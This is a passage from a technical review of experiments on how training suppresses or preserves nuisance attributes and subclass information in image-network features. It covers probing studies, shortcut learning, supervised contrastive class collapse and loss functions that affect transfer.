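When a program draws the images, every attribute can vary independently of the class, so the label doesn't help a probe predict a nuisance attribute. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on such images and compared how well linear probes could decode the attributes before and after training. The nuisance attributes became harder to decode, but accuracy stayed above chance.

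### The images, networks and probes

The main dataset, Trifeature, has ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. It contains 100,000 images, 100 for each combination, with the shape at a random position and both shape and texture rotated by up to 45 degrees. For each experiment, Hermann and Lampinen chose one attribute as the target and trained a network to sort 3,430 images into seven classes by that attribute. They held out three values of each of the other two attributes for validation, so a network trained to classify colour was tested on shapes that were not in its training set.

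The second collection consists of Navon letters, in which small copies of one letter form the outline of a large one, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Pairing each of the 26 letters with the 25 others, in five positions, gives 3,250 images. The networks learned 23 classes, so chance is 1/23 (4.3%), compared with 1/7 (14.3%) for Trifeature.

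The two architectures were ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older image network in which fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones. Hermann and Lampinen trained them for 90 epochs and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. They then froze the network and fitted linear probes to its upper layers, using images with uncorrelated attributes. In AlexNet they probed the last convolutional layer (after pooling) and the two fully connected layers before the classifier. They had narrowed the second of these, the penultimate layer, to 29 units for Trifeature and 95 for the letters. In ResNet-50 they probed the features before and after the final averaging over image positions.

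For each probe, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, including no weight decay, and kept the best. This makes it less likely that a probe missed a weakly encoded attribute because of a penalty on large weights.

They fitted the same probes to an untrained network. They call an attribute enhanced if it is more decodable after training than before, and suppressed if it is less decodable. A suppressed attribute may still be decodable well above chance.

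### Accuracy before and after training

Probes could decode much about the images even from networks with random weights. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50, while shape was less decodable and texture least. For the Navon letters, probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified both shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy. In ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25% before the averaging step and slightly lower after it. Accuracy also fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers but was still above chance at the penultimate layer. A decline from layer to layer therefore doesn't show that training removed an attribute, because random weights produce the same decline.

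Hermann and Lampinen could decode the target attribute with high accuracy from every layer they probed, and training raised that accuracy wherever it was not already at its maximum. Accuracy for the nuisance attributes generally fell below that of the same layer in an untrained network but stayed above chance, in both architectures and both collections. In AlexNet, the nuisance attributes were most decodable at the last convolutional layer and became less so towards the penultimate layer.

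The above-chance accuracy rules out exact collapse on the images used for probing. Uniform shrinkage would not have changed the probes' accuracy, so the drop means that the nuisance attributes either shrank more than the variation around them or moved into a form that the linear probes could not recover.

A published NeurIPS review of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) objected that colour is an easier task than shape, and shape easier than texture, so difficulty alone would predict all the results. Difficulty could explain the order of the attributes, but it doesn't explain why a colour probe does worse on a network trained on shape than on the same architecture with random weights. The NeurIPS meta-review also listed uncontrolled difficulty as an open concern, along with whether the results transfer to natural images.

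### Two attributes that predict the same label

In natural images, several attributes often predict the class. To study this, Hermann and Lampinen made training sets in which two attributes were perfectly correlated. For example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could classify by shape, by colour or by both. The images for the probes again had uncorrelated attributes, so a probe for shape could not succeed by using colour.

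| Attributes that predict the label | Network | More decodable after training | Suppressed, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | AlexNet | Colour | Shape, at the last convolutional and first fully connected layers |
| Shape and texture | AlexNet | Shape | Texture, at the last convolutional layer |
| Shape and colour | ResNet-50 | Colour | Shape, after averaging |
| Shape and texture | ResNet-50 | Shape | None reported |

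In each pair, the attribute that was more decodable before training was also more decodable afterward. Decoding accuracy for the other attribute sometimes fell below its level in the untrained network, even though that attribute predicted every training label.

The cross-entropy loss suggests a mechanism. For each training image, the gradient on the score of the correct class is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. With seven classes, $p$ starts near 1/7, so the gradient is about 0.86 in size. Once colour alone has raised $p$ to 0.99, it is 0.01, and the error signal for learning shape is 86 times weaker. Researchers call this gradient starvation, which *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) describes as the learning of one predictive feature inhibiting the learning of another. Meanwhile, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, which may help explain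 why shape ends up below its starting point.

According to this account, the early part of training matters most. Consistent with this, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that networks that saw a highly predictive texture early in training often failed later, when the texture did not match the object. A less predictive texture reduced or delayed the problem, but fine-tuning on images with a predictive texture could quickly bring it back.

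Hermann and Lampinen also varied how often the two attributes matched. As the match rate rose from 10%, which is chance for ten values, the nuisance attribute became a better guide to the label but was still suppressed by roughly the same amount. It became slightly more decodable than in an untrained network only when the match rate reached 90%.

The order of colour, shape and texture does not hold in general. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed attributes from images and measured how much classification accuracy remained. Accuracy was highest with only shape, lower with only texture, and almost gone with only colour. This test measures which attributes a classifier uses, not which ones a probe can decode, but it suggests that the dominance of colour depends on the dataset.

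### An easy cue and a more reliable one

The competition can also suppress the cue that better predicts the label. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen replaced the images with lists of 32 binary numbers. The first 16 contained an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The second 16 contained a hard cue, the XOR of two inputs (1 when exactly one of them is 1), which a single linear layer cannot extract. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy cue's agreement from 50% to 100%. They trained a plain five-layer network on 256 examples.

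When the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard cue. An ideal classifier would have followed the hard cue whenever the two disagreed and been right 90% of the time. The easy cue had an advantage before training, when a probe could decode it with about 75% accuracy but could decode the hard cue only at chance.

At the last hidden layer, a probe could reliably decode the hard cue only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes with 64 hidden units, trained on 2,048 examples, did only slightly better. Single input values could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the list that did not predict the label. If both inputs to the XOR were decodable at that rate, with independent errors, combining them would give the correct XOR in $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of cases. The hard cue is therefore better described as never computed than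 as computed and then erased. An attribute such as colour is available from the start, so if it is "suppressed", information about it is actually lost.

In these experiments, the easy and hard cues need different kinds of computation. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, removed this difference by making both cues linear in the input and giving one a larger amplitude. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers could still rely on the larger cue when it was less predictive, and more so with greater depth, while linear networks showed little of this bias. A ResNet-18 showed the same bias on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the class. It over-relied on the circle's colour when the circle took up more of the image, even if that colour was the less reliable guide. This answers part of the reviewers' complaint about difficulty,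 although these experiments tested the networks' decisions and did not use probes.

The XOR result probably depends on the small training set. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs $L$ bits to describe, plus $D$ bits for each of the $N$ examples to correct its predictions, for a total of $L+ND$. The harder rule becomes cheaper once

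$$N > \frac{L_{\text{hard}}-L_{\text{easy}}}{D_{\text{easy}}-D_{\text{hard}}}.$$

$D$ is 0.72 bits for a cue that is right 80% of the time and 0.47 bits for one that is right 90% of the time. With 256 examples, the harder rule saves about 65 bits, so it loses to the easier one if it takes over 65 more bits to describe. With ten times as many examples, its description could be about 650 bits longer before it lost.

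Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, and networks trained on more data relied on the digit's shape. Across their experiments, including some with a third, more complex cue, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976. Therefore, if a network trained on a small dataset suppresses a reliable attribute, this is only weak evidence that networks trained on millions of images would do the same.

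### Networks trained to report every attribute

Hermann and Lampinen had also noticed that a network trained to predict both the easy and the hard cue had features similar to those of a network trained on the easy cue alone. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) followed this up in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to predict several independent attributes through separate outputs, so that the attributes no longer competed as predictors of one label.

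They reverse the direction of a probe, using linear regression to predict the feature vectors from the attribute, and record the share of the features' total variance that the attribute explains. In their experiment with a plain network, the easy attribute was a single binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network output both with perfect accuracy on new inputs. In a later account of this experiment, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy attribute explained over 50% of the variance at the penultimate layer and the hard one about 5%.

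The network's final layer is a linear classifier, so its perfect score proves that the hard attribute was linearly decodable. An attribute can therefore be present even if it accounts for little of the variance, but an analysis that keeps only the directions of largest variance can miss it. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components, the easy attribute was still perfectly decodable, but decoding of the hard one was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. Training the network on additional easy attributes pushed the hard one into even later components.

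Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard attribute first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can compute a nonlinear attribute through different intermediate steps, so they then also counted the variance from every pattern of the four inputs, and the gap disappeared. In one exception to the general pattern, the hard attribute accounted for slightly more variance in fully trained networks with moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam optimizer.

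The image experiments qualify the order found in 2020. When networks were trained to report colour, texture and shape together, colour explained the most variance in convolutional networks without residual connections (links that carry a layer's input past it). In ResNets, shape explained the most even though the networks still learned colour fastest, so the attribute that is easiest to learn does not always explain the most variance. In images with three objects and two-way labels, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both kinds of network, and most of the differences had faded by the penultimate layer.

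All these attributes were targets, so the experiments show how unequally a network can encode task-relevant attributes but don't test what happens to task-irrelevant ones.

### How far the features had contracted

Hermann and Lampinen worked at about the same time as Papyan and colleagues and did not measure NC1, so the link between suppression and neural collapse is an inference. There are reasons to doubt that their networks had collapsed very far. They kept the version with the best validation accuracy, which can come well before the end of training, and they trained for only about 4,900 steps on Trifeature. At their learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.0001, the time scale that Sakamoto and Sato derived for collapse is about 33 million steps. This comparison is rough because that figure is an upper bound for plain gradient descent, and Hermann and Lampinen used Adam.

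The way they chose networks could also have exaggerated the suppression. The validation images had nuisance values absent from training, so the choice may have favoured networks whose features responded little to those attributes.

Suppression also occurs without classes to collapse. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on Trifeature by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of an image and tell them apart from other images. When the matching was easy, linear probes recovered colour well and shape and texture poorly. When it was hard, they recovered shape and texture better and colour worse. Texture was always more decodable than shape, the reverse of the 2020 result, and *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) also found that shape was the weak attribute under contrastive training.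 A drop in probe accuracy is therefore not specific to neural collapse.

A more direct measurement of contraction comes from Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They used inputs with three independent binary attributes, eight inputs in all, and networks with 32 hidden units. Some networks learned a rule based on one attribute, and others learned an XOR of two. Rubruck and colleagues then calculated the participation ratio of the eight hidden feature vectors,

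$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and $k$ if it spreads equally over $k$ directions. It was 1.09 after the one-attribute rule and 2.93 after XOR.

A ratio of 1.09 is close to what two fully collapsed classes would give, but the features could still encode the nuisance attributes. Suppose the target attribute has variance 1 along its own direction and the two nuisance attributes have variance $v$ each. Then $(1+2v)^2/(1+2v^2)=1.09$ gives $v\approx0.022$, so each nuisance attribute would still shift the features about 15% as much as the target does. A probe could decode both nuisance attributes perfectly from noiseless features, although noise like the kind Rubruck and colleagues added to the hidden units during training would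 make this harder.

The contraction affected later learning. In the next task, one attribute determined the label for six of the eight inputs, and the other two were exceptions that required the remaining attributes. Without a special training schedule, networks that had first learned the one-attribute rule reached 70.8% accuracy on the exceptions, compared with 73.8% after XOR. Gradually introducing the exceptions raised accuracy on them by 5.1 percentage points after the one-attribute rule, but only 1.8 points after XOR. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer at its random starting weights, so that the first task could not contract the features, the gain was about 11 points in both groups.

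## Experiments that hide subclasses behind coarse labels

Few photo datasets record the position or lighting of every object, but any dataset with class labels can be used to create a nuisance attribute. Researchers merge several classes under one coarse label, train a network on the coarse labels, and test whether its features still separate the original classes, now called subclasses. In these experiments, ordinary classifiers have kept subclasses almost perfectly decodable, while some networks trained with supervised contrastive learning, a loss that pulls the features of same-class inputs together, have lost most of the subclass information.

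### Ten classes under five labels

Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They paired the classes by number, without regard to appearance, and random pairs gave similar results. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels for 350 epochs. In the main run, with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, the network classified every training image correctly, NC1 fell, and the five class means approached a simplex ETF.

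NC1 doesn't measure variation at right angles to the class means, but Yang and colleagues also measured distances in all directions. They computed $D_{ij}$, the average squared distance between feature vectors from original classes $i$ and $j$, for every pair of classes. If the coarse labels alone determined the features, dogs would lie as close to airplanes as to other dogs.

Early in training, the features formed ten clusters, one for each original class, although the network was trained on only five labels. After training accuracy reached 100%, the two clusters in each merged pair moved closer together, but dogs remained closer to other dogs than to airplanes. The final features had five tight clusters, each containing two smaller ones. Yang and colleagues still saw this structure after 1,000 epochs, but for that run they show only distances and a two-dimensional map, not probe accuracy.

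They also tried the reverse, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. The features again formed ten clusters first. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, even though the network had learned to tell their training images apart.

### Recovering the ten classes

To measure how much subclass information remained, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the ten classes from the features of the five-label network, without using the original labels:

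1. They took the penultimate feature vectors of the training images in one merged class.
2. They reduced these vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours.
3. They split the resulting map into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two cluster centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
4. After doing this for all five merged classes, they had ten reconstructed labels. They fitted a linear probe to predict these labels from the full feature vectors.
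5. They ran the probe on the original CIFAR-10 test set. The clusters have no names, so they tried every way of matching clusters to classes and kept the best.

The probe classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. A classifier given only the coarse label could reach at most 50%, and choosing the best matching of clusters to labels would raise the accuracy of a random clustering by only about one percentage point.

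Proportional shrinking does not affect a probe's accuracy, nor does it affect t-SNE, which scales its neighbourhoods to the local density of points. The 93% accuracy therefore limits how much faster the subclass signal could have shrunk than the variation around it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, this accuracy requires a shift $a$ of about 1.5 times the noise $s$. The clustering also shows that the subclass was the main division inside each cluster, which a probe with true labels could not show.

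### Where the subclasses merged

The result depends on the architecture. A DenseNet-121 behaved like the ResNet-18, but in a VGG-18 the distances within a merged pair shrank together from early in training, and dogs ended up about as close to airplanes as to other dogs. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

The VGG result comes from average distances, which can miss a decodable subclass. Suppose the features scatter evenly over 512 directions with standard deviation $s$, and two subclasses are shifted by $+2s$ and $-2s$ along one direction. A probe would be right 97.7% of the time. But the average squared distance would be $1024s^2$ within a subclass and $1040s^2$ between subclasses, a difference of 1.6% that would be hard to see on a heatmap. The VGG network lacked the large gaps found in the ResNet, but a probe might still have told its subclasses apart.

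Yang and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and some preserved the subclasses more clearly than others. The combination with the highest learning rate and weight decay did not reach a low training error. In a separate experiment with a small network and synthetic Gaussian clusters, weight decay made no difference, but training lasted only 1,000 steps. Adding input dimensions or hidden units made the subclasses more distinct.

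The strongest limit is how much the merged classes look alike. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 superclasses of five, such as "aquatic mammals". A ResNet-18 trained on the 20 superclasses separated only some of the classes inside them. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles, though it separated both from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and it mixed crabs with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the subclasses separated much better. The 93% from CIFAR-10 therefore applies to pairs as different as dogs and airplanes, and the figure may well be lower for pairs as similar as spaniels and greyhounds.

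### A theorem for four clusters

The theorem that Yang and colleagues proved concerns inputs from four Gaussian clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label $+1$, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label $-1$. The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the plain sum of the hidden activations. For two inputs $x_1,x_2$ from cluster 1 and an input $x_3$ from cluster 2, the hidden features $h$ after training satisfy, with high probability,

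$$\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \ll \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_3)\rVert .$$

Inputs from the same cluster are thus much closer together than inputs that merely have the same label.

This happens because the random starting weights make many hidden neurons respond positively to cluster 1 and negatively to cluster 2, and training does not reverse these signs during the period the proof covers. Meanwhile, the neurons align more with the cluster centres than with the noise in individual examples, so inputs from the same cluster get similar features.

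The theorem covers only a short stretch of training, which ends while the weighted sum entering each neuron is still below 1. It assumes no weight decay and requires far more input dimensions than examples (Yang and colleagues' illustrative scaling allows about 83 examples in a million dimensions). It therefore explains why subclasses appear early, but the evidence that they survive through the terminal phase comes from the experiments.

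### Supervised contrastive learning

A classifier trained with cross-entropy compares each feature vector with the weight vectors of the final layer. Supervised contrastive learning, which Khosla and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares feature vectors directly with one another. The network scales every feature vector $z_i$ to the same length, here 1. For an input $i$ in a batch, let $P(i)$ be the other inputs in the batch with the same label. The loss for that input is

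$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_i,z_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\langle z_i,z_k\rangle/\tau)} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when features of the same class point in the same direction and features of other classes point in different directions. After training, researchers usually freeze the network and fit a linear classifier to its features.

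The contrastive loss acts on subclasses more directly than cross-entropy does, because any difference between the features of a dog and an airplane lowers $\langle z_i,z_j\rangle$ and so weakens the attraction term for that pair. With cross-entropy, a difference orthogonal to all the weight vectors affects the loss only through the penalties on weights and features.

The ideal outcome is still the same. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the contrastive loss, and cross-entropy with a limit on feature length, each reach their minimum exactly when each class sits at one vertex of a simplex. Both results assume classes of equal size, enough dimensions and unconstrained features. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for a related loss, whose minimum also places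 all altered copies of an image at one point.

In practice, the contrastive loss gets closer to this ideal. Graf and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100,000 steps with each loss, and the contrastive loss produced tighter clusters of training features and class means closer to a simplex. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), supervised contrastive training can drive features towards collapse, which standard training does not enforce in practice.

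### Class collapse measured with probes

Researchers call the loss of distinctions within a class "class collapse", but they use the term in two ways. Graf and colleagues mean that all training inputs of a class have the same feature vector, while others mean that no linear probe can recover the subclass of a new input.

In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with two coarse labels, animals (six classes) and vehicles (four), using either cross-entropy or supervised contrastive loss. A linear probe then identified the ten original classes with 71.1% accuracy after cross-entropy training and 51.8% after supervised contrastive training. A classifier that knew only the coarse label could reach 20% by always guessing the same kind of animal and the same kind of vehicle. The contrastive features therefore still held a good deal of subclass information,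 though they had lost much more than the cross-entropy features.

The gap almost disappeared with other datasets and coarse labels. On CIFAR-100 with its 20 official superclasses, subclasses were decoded slightly more accurately from the contrastive features (56.1%) than from the cross-entropy features (54.2%). On handwritten digits labeled "below five" or "five or above", the ten digits could be decoded with more than 95% accuracy after training with either loss. Chen and colleagues attribute the large drop in subclass accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the small number of coarse classes, which makes collapse easier, but the digit experiment also had only two coarse classes. The visual distinctness of the subclasses probably also matters.

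These networks were small vision transformers, which Chen and colleagues trained for 600 epochs without weight decay. They combined the contrastive loss with a cross-entropy loss, so the contrastive loss alone may have a larger effect than they measured.

### Why minimizing the loss need not erase subclasses

A network can give all training images of a class identical features and still separate the subclasses of new images. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* for a linear network with a simplified contrastive loss. Each input is the sum of a class feature (for example, dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), an irrelevant feature (a background of grass or forest) and noise.

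Suppose being fluffy shifts a dog's features by $+a$ and being smooth-haired shifts them by $-a$. At the minimum of the loss, fluffy and smooth-haired dogs in the training set must have the same feature vector, so something has to cancel the shift. When there are far more input dimensions than training examples, each training image has noise in its own direction. The weights can map the noise of each fluffy dog to $-a$ and the noise of each smooth-haired dog to $+a$. The noise in a new photograph points in a different direction, so it doesn't cancel the shift. Xue and colleagues showed that, with high probability, the loss has a minimum at which a linear classifier can predict the subclass of new inputs almost perfectly.

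This solution needs extra weights for every training image. Giving fluffiness, the subclass feature, zero weight brings the training features together without them. Among all the minima of the loss, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights does this if fluffiness averages zero, and a linear probe on its features then predicts the subclass of new inputs no better than chance. If the average is not zero, a trace of fluffiness remains, but it shrinks as the training set grows.

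Whether subclasses remain distinguishable therefore depends not on the loss alone but on which solution training reaches, since many have equally low loss. A bias toward small weights makes collapse more likely.

### Subclasses learned and then unlearned

Gradient descent can learn subclasses before collapsing them. Xue and colleagues proved that it learns the subclass feature early in training if the feature's average over the data is large enough. The early updates follow the strongest direction shared by the class averages, and a subclass feature with a non-zero average contributes to that direction. In a simulation, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated at epoch 45, and the subclasses within each class later merged. This merging is unproven, but Xue and colleagues conjecture that it happens because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions.

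They found the same sequence in a ResNet-18 trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 with the standard supervised contrastive loss. A linear probe's accuracy on the 100 subclasses rose for about 200 epochs, reaching roughly 80% for some subclasses, and then fell. Superclass accuracy did not drop. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, and the reported subclass accuracy for this loss is 26.1%, not far above the 20% expected from knowing the superclass and guessing among its five subclasses.

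Adding an unsupervised contrastive loss, which rewards features that tell two dogs apart, raised the figure to 41.4%.

### Conditions for preventing class collapse

How much of the unsupervised loss does a network need? Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out the exact threshold for features that training can place anywhere. They minimize

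$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{sup}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{self}},$$

where $L_{\text{sup}}$ attracts different images of the same class and $L_{\text{self}}$ attracts altered copies of the same image. Both losses repel everything else in the batch. With $m$ classes and $n$ images per class, the best features avoid collapse if and only if

$$\alpha>\frac{mn-1+E}{mn-n+nE},\qquad E=\exp\!\left(\frac{m}{(m-1)\tau}\right).$$

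For ten classes and many images per class, the threshold is 0.549 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.804 at 0.9. At the common temperature of 0.1, with 200 images per class, it is about 0.005. The threshold always exceeds $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images per class. In the original supervised contrastive loss, an image's own altered copy is one of $2n-1$ same-class partners. This corresponds to an $\alpha$ of roughly $1/(2n-1)$, which is below the threshold.

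With equal weights for the two losses ($\alpha=0.5$), collapse does not occur if the temperature is below about $1/\ln m$, where $m$ is the number of classes. A temperature of 0.1 therefore avoids collapse for up to about 22,000 classes.

The theory also predicts the variance within classes, on a scale where the total variance is at most 1. For ten classes, $\alpha=0.5$ and a temperature of 0.1, the predicted variance within classes is about 0.20 with 10 images per class in a batch and 0.52 with 200. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with these batch sizes, and the measured variance closely matched the predictions, even though the features had fewer dimensions than the proof requires.

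But avoiding collapse in this sense does not guarantee that a probe can find the subclasses. In the optimal arrangement, all images of a class are equally far from one another, so two spaniels are as far apart as a spaniel and a greyhound. Chen and colleagues had already encountered this problem. When they added a loss that pushes apart images of the same class, subclass accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.8% to 77.1%, but it dropped to 41.7% when they removed data augmentation from this loss. A loss that only spreads features out does not determine which images end up close together, so something else, such as the network's similar treatment of similar images, has to group the spaniels.

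The effect on probes can also be small because they use a different layer from the one where variance is measured. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and measured variance at the output of a projector, a small network that they discarded after training. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the variance from 0.014 to 0.133, but average probe accuracy on 11 other image datasets rose only from 68.0% to 69.1%. The probes used the layer before the projector, which evidently retained much of the information missing from the projector's output.

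### Why the results differ

The table compares subclass accuracy on test images with the best score possible from the coarse label alone.

| Study | Training | Coarse labels | Best score from label alone | Subclass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Ordinary classification | 5 arbitrary pairs (CIFAR-10) | 50% | over 93% |
| Chen and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 20% | 71.1% |
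| Chen and colleagues | Supervised contrastive with cross-entropy | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 20% | 51.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 20 superclasses (CIFAR-100) | 20% | 54.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Supervised contrastive with cross-entropy | 20 superclasses (CIFAR-100) | 20% | 56.1% |
| Xue and colleagues | Supervised contrastive | 20 superclasses (CIFAR-100) | 20% | 26.1% |

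The two CIFAR-10 results from Chen and colleagues show that the loss explains part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because supervised contrastive training on the same CIFAR-100 superclasses gave 56.1% in one study and 26.1% in the other. The networks in the two studies differed in architecture, training length and whether the loss included cross-entropy, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

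The form of the class targets also matters. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a large contrastive model, trained on species photographs, that kept variation within species in directions orthogonal to the differences between species. The model matches each photograph to an embedding of the species' taxonomic name. These names reflect the hierarchy of the tree of life, so related species have similar targets and the targets do not form a simplex.

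Training length seems to matter most when subclasses look alike. Both Yang and colleagues and Xue and colleagues saw subclasses emerge early in training, before the coarse labels came to dominate. Dogs and airplanes remained distinct after 1,000 epochs of ordinary training, while the contrastive network began to lose the CIFAR-100 subclasses after about 200 epochs. But Xue and colleagues used the official superclasses, which group similar classes, and ordinary training had also blurred some of the classes within those superclasses. Training a contrastive network on the arbitrary CIFAR-10 pairs would separate the effect of the loss from that of similarity.

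Finally, subclass information can be missing from the features of training images but present in those of new images. In the wasteful solution that Xue and colleagues constructed, all training images of a class have the same feature vector, so a probe fitted on them could not learn to tell subclasses apart, even though one fitted on new images would recover the subclass almost perfectly. A test for lost subclasses should therefore fit and evaluate the probe on images that were not used to train the network.

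## Experiments that strengthen or weaken collapse

If collapse makes other attributes harder to read, changing how far a network collapses should change what probes can recover. Researchers have varied collapse by changing the loss, adding penalties, freezing layers and switching optimizers. Most of them measured transfer by freezing the trained network and fitting a linear probe to classify images from a new dataset. Networks with more compact classes usually transferred worse, but NC1 poorly predicted how much worse.

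### Losses that separate classes more

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. The baseline was ordinary cross-entropy, and the alternatives included label smoothing (which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others), a penalty on large class scores, and squared error. They then fitted linear probes to the frozen penultimate features on eight other image datasets.

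They measured class separation with the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}} .$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs. $R^2$ is 1 when all feature vectors of a class point the same way. For feature vectors of length 1 and classes of equal size, it is the share of total variance that lies between classes. Unlike the usual NC1 formula, $R^2$ includes variation in every direction.

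| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | $R^2$ | Average probe accuracy, eight datasets | Probe accuracy, car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 76% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 74% | 54.8% |
| Penalty on class scores | 77.7% | 0.601 | 71% | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 66% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 48% | 15.3% |

Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93. All the alternatives matched or beat cross-entropy on ImageNet, so the networks that transferred badly were not worse at the task they were trained on.

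The damage was confined to the late layers. The networks' features were very similar until about the last third of the layers, whichever loss they had trained with. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the layers on each new dataset, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss. (Retraining doesn't always hide the difference. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* compared checkpoints from pretraining and found that the more collapsed ones did worse even after fine-tuning.)

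Replacing cross-entropy with squared error lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points on car models but by only 10 on CIFAR-10. A plausible reason is that ImageNet has just a few broad categories of car, so car models mostly differ within an ImageNet class, while the airplanes, dogs and ships of CIFAR-10 belong to different ImageNet classes. On a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which have ImageNet classes, networks with slightly more separation than the baseline did slightly better.

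Kornblith and colleagues also fitted new probes for the original 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on. The cross-entropy features did worst on this test, and features with more class separation did substantially better. The networks with more separation therefore had better features for the classes they had trained on, but worse features for other classes.

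One test used probes to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, with labels unrelated to ImageNet's objects. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where chance is 50%. On the larger of two test sets, the cross-entropy features scored best for four conditions and tied for best on the fifth. For edema (fluid in the lungs), they scored 79.9%, compared with 72.2% for the squared-error features.

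None of these networks had collapsed very far. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is $1/R^2-1$, which gives 1.87 for cross-entropy and 0.18 for squared error. Even with squared error, the standard deviation within classes was about 43% of that between them. The experiment compares loose clusters with somewhat tighter ones, and the trend may not continue to NC1 values near zero.

### Turning up the temperature

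Replacing cross-entropy with squared error changes much more than separation. Kornblith and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with the cosine softmax loss, which scores class $c$ by dividing the cosine between the feature vector and $w_c$ by a temperature $\tau$, then adding a bias for that class.

The temperature determines how closely a feature vector has to align with its class's weight vector to make the loss small. Suppose an image's feature vector has cosine 0.2 with its own class's weight vector and 0 with the other 999, with no biases. At $\tau=0.01$ its score is 20 and the network gives the correct class a probability above 0.99999, so moving the features closer together would barely reduce the loss. At $\tau=0.08$ a cosine of 0.6 gives a probability of only 0.64, and a cosine of 1 gives 0.996, so the loss keeps pulling the features of each class towards a single direction.

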